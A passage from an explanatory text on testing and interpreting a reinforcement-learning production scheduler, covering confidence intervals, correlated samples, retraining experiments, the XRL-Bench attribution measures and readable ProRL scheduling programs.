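The predicted change appears in 57 of the 60 states (95%). The 95% Wilson confidence interval for this share runs from about 86% to 98%. This is enough to establish that the rule holds in at least 80% of such states, but not in at least 90%. If it held in exactly 90%, 57 or more successes would still occur about 14% of the time.

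The analyst should draw a new sample and fix its size beforehand, because adding weeks until the lower end of the interval passes 90% makes a false success more likely. With 140 new weeks, 133 successes would put the lower end just above 90%.

In one of the exceptions with a small effect, the probability might have risen from 0.97 to 0.99. The log-odds would then have risen by 1.1, so the network clearly responds to the flag, but the state still counts against the rule. The state in which product 8 became less probable may suggest a condition that the rule left out, which the analyst could test on new weeks.

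The 60 states come from different weeks because successive decisions in one schedule aren't independent. Each lot changes the state only slightly, and the scheduler's choice becomes part of the next state. In the recorded run of 33 lots of product 5, the flags hardly changed and the stocks changed in small steps. If the setup rule held at one of those decisions, it would probably hold at the next, so 33 successes might be little more evidence for the rule than one.

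A common formula for the effective number of independent observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the total number of decisions, $m$ is the number from each week and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same week. With 20 decisions from each of three weeks and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 decisions are worth about six independent ones. The interval from 86% to 98% would then be far too narrow.

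### Which test supports which claim

Changing the inputs shows how the scheduler's output responds in the kinds of state that the analyst sampled. Other claims about the rule need other tests:

| Test | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Simulating the rest of the week from altered states | Following the rule helps the factory |
| Comparing the scheduler's choices with a hand-written rule | The rule accounts for most of the scheduler's choices |
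| Retraining without the setup penalty | The penalty makes schedulers follow the rule |
| Explaining schedulers with known rules | The attribution method gives the right verdict |

In the appliance model, the processing times and final-assembly schedules are fixed, so two simulations that start from the same state will be identical if the scheduler always takes the most likely action. The analyst can then override a single decision, making product 5 in one run and product 8 in the other, and let the scheduler take over again. The difference in idle time and setup effort at the end of the week is the effect of that choice. The analyst can also lower a stock and simulate onwards to see how quickly the scheduler recovers from a shortage.

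Planners could write their rule as "repeat the last product unless another product's criticality is above 0.5, and then make the most critical one". Always repeating the last product would already match most of the scheduler's choices, so the analyst should count agreement separately at the states where the written rule changes product. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the network calculates criticality. The planners should also simulate the rule by itself, since the factory may not need a neural network if the rule produces equally good plans.

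**Retraining.** To find out whether the reward causes the scheduler to repeat products, the developers could train five new schedulers with the penalty on setup effort and five with its weight set to 0, using different random seeds. They would then run the same flag test on all ten. If the penalty made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that the five schedulers trained with it showed the five largest effects. If both groups repeat products equally often, the habit must come from something else, such as what the last product reveals about stocks. The result would apply to the training procedure, but the particular network in the factory could still have learned its habit in another way.

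Ten schedulers would take about eight million simulated decisions, based on the average that Müller and colleagues report for successful runs with lots of 50.

The developers could also train 20 networks to imitate a hand-written scheduler that takes setup effort into account, and 20 to imitate one that ignores it. All 40 should have the last-product flags as inputs, because disconnecting the flags would make their attributions exactly zero and the test too easy. After direct tests confirm what each network learned, an analyst who doesn't know which is which would use only the attributions to judge whether each network takes setup effort into account.

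Suppose the analyst finds support for the setup rule in 18 of the 20 networks that follow it and in 8 of the 20 that don't. The sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 60%. If a new scheduler is as likely to follow the rule as not, finding support raises the probability that it does from 50% to only 69%. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* proposed a related kind of benchmark, with tasks simple enough that a decision tree can represent the best policy.

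### Measures of fidelity and stability

Researchers can also score explanations without knowing the true rule. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven attribution methods on four games whose states are lists of numbers, and five methods on two games with images. It measured fidelity by changing the features that a method ranked as important or unimportant, and stability by the relative change in the explanation after a small change in the input.

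The table shows results for three methods on Cart Pole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart. TabularSHAP, the researchers' own method, trains a group of decision trees to imitate the agent and then explains the trees. The fidelity scores summarise the results for different numbers of disturbed features.

| Measure | Better if | DeepSHAP | Integrated Gradients | TabularSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
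| Decisions unchanged after setting important features to zero (AIM) | low | 0.377 | 0.260 | 0.134 |
| Decisions unchanged after setting unimportant features to zero (AUM) | high | 0.740 | 0.837 | 0.960 |
| Change in output after adding noise to important features (PGI) | high | 0.651 | 0.654 | 0.452 |
| Change in output after adding noise to unimportant features (PGU) | low | 0.324 | 0.311 | 0.522 |
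| Relative change in the explanation (RIS) | low | 21.1 | 13.7 | 30.7 |

TabularSHAP has by far the best scores when zeros replace the features. With noise instead of zeros, however, the features it ranks as unimportant affect the output more than those it ranks as important. So an analyst could call the same explanation faithful or unfaithful, depending on the measure.

DeepSHAP had the most stable explanations in two of the four games with numerical states. But in Flappy Bird, setting the features DeepSHAP rated important to zero left the decision unchanged more often than doing the same to the unimportant ones (0.542 against 0.472). Xiong and colleagues link the poor results in this game to the imbalance in the agent's actions, since it does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. The appliance scheduler's choices are also unbalanced, favouring product 5.

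A bigger weakness of these measures for testing a domain rule is that they ignore direction. An explanation could identify stock as the most important feature, give it the wrong sign every time and still get a high fidelity score. An explanation that never changed would also be perfectly stable. Xiong and colleagues ranked the features by both signed and absolute score and reported whichever ranking gave the better result, which makes the methods look somewhat better than they would in ordinary use.

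The benchmark covers only games and does not include Input x Gradient. Applying it to the appliance line would require different disturbances, because setting all eight last-product flags to zero, or adding noise to a stock figure but not to net demand, creates impossible states.

### Using attributions to choose the tests

Attributions can still help an analyst decide what to test first. Xiong and colleagues describe a trained bot in the online game *Naraka: Bladepoint* that kept making an extra attack before a special move. SHAP scores for the unexpected decision pointed to a feature that marked the special move as unavailable. This led the engineers to a bug that made the game treat the bot as if it had left the ground. After they fixed it, the bot learned the correct sequence, which confirmed the cause.

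For the appliance scheduler, the unexplained score for the stock of product 6 is an obvious candidate for this kind of test. An analyst could add and remove units of product 6 in the simulator to see whether the scheduler responds to them. The apparent competition between products 1 and 3 in the copied network is another good candidate, and an analyst could test the original network to see whether it exists there too.

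A feature with a low attribution score may still matter, so the analyst should test every quantity the rule mentions, whatever its score, along with a few low-scoring features chosen at random. If several of the randomly chosen features have large effects, the attributions are a poor guide to what needs testing.

Direct tests can miss things too. Changing one stock at a time won't reveal an interaction in which low stock of product 8 matters only when product 5 is also low. To measure it, the analyst needs four runs:

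$$\text{interaction} = f(\text{both low}) - f(\text{only 8 low}) - f(\text{only 5 low}) + f(\text{neither low}).$$

If the stock of each of eight products can be either normal or low, there are 256 combinations. Testing all of them at 60 states takes 15,360 runs of the network, which requires little compute but covers only one size of shortage. Five stock levels per product would give 390,625 combinations for each state. Simulating the rest of the week after each change takes far more compute than running the network once.

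Even if the rule held in all 60 sampled states, it could still fail in nearly 5% of the states the sample was drawn from. The result would be even weaker evidence about situations the simulator never produces, such as a final-assembly station breaking down for a day.

### Schedulers written as programs

Some researchers avoid these problems by making the scheduler readable. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, which learns a short program instead of a neural network. The paper tests ProRL on job shop problems, where each job has to pass through several machines and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible.

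A ProRL program is either a dispatching rule or an if-else statement with a smaller program in each branch. Each condition is a weighted sum of five numbers that describe the state. One program that ProRL found has two conditions:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    choose the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
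    choose the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    choose the job whose next operation is shortest
```

LD and JD describe how unevenly the remaining work is spread over machines and jobs. AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available, and ST describes how much the remaining operations differ in length.

We can calculate exactly when this program changes its rule, without background data or a sample of states. If the other four numbers are all 0.5, it chooses the job with the most work remaining when ST is below about 0.63, and the job with the fewest operations remaining when ST is above that.

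ProRL searches for a program by making random changes to the structure of the current one. It tunes the weights of each new version by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose which weights to try next, then keeps the best version and repeats. Hu and colleagues limited the programs to a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand.

They measured performance by how much longer a schedule takes than the best one known. The table gives averages for three of their 16 main problem sets. CP-SAT is a conventional optimisation solver, which they ran with a time limit of one hour.

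| Jobs × machines | ProRL | Neural network choosing among the same rules | Best single rule | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 9.14% | 16.96% | 17.71% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 (DMU set) | 16.18% | 22.48% | 26.38% | 4.40% |
| 100 × 20 | 1.02% | 7.06% | 7.74% | 3.90% |

ProRL beat the neural network that chose among the same dispatching rules on all 16 sets, and it beat CP-SAT on the largest problems. However, the strongest version of one method that uses a neural network to build whole schedules had better results than ProRL on 12 of the 16 sets. ProRL's readability therefore came with worse results on most sets, though the difference was often small.

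Training took about 22 minutes per problem, compared with more than an hour for the neural network that chose among rules. But Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each problem, so the results don't show how well one program would handle new weeks in a factory. The problems also had no setup effort. The researchers did not test whether planners understood the programs, though they call studies with people a valuable next step. A planner may be able to read a weighted sum of five abstract quantities but find little meaning in it.

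A program for the appliance line could use criticality and the last product directly. If it repeated the last product unless another product's criticality exceeded 0.5, planners could read the setup rule and its exception in a single line. They would still need simulations to measure how much idle time and setup effort the program caused.

A decision tree is similarly clear because each branch tests a stated condition. This works only if the tree or program makes the factory's decisions, rather than imitating a neural network that makes them.
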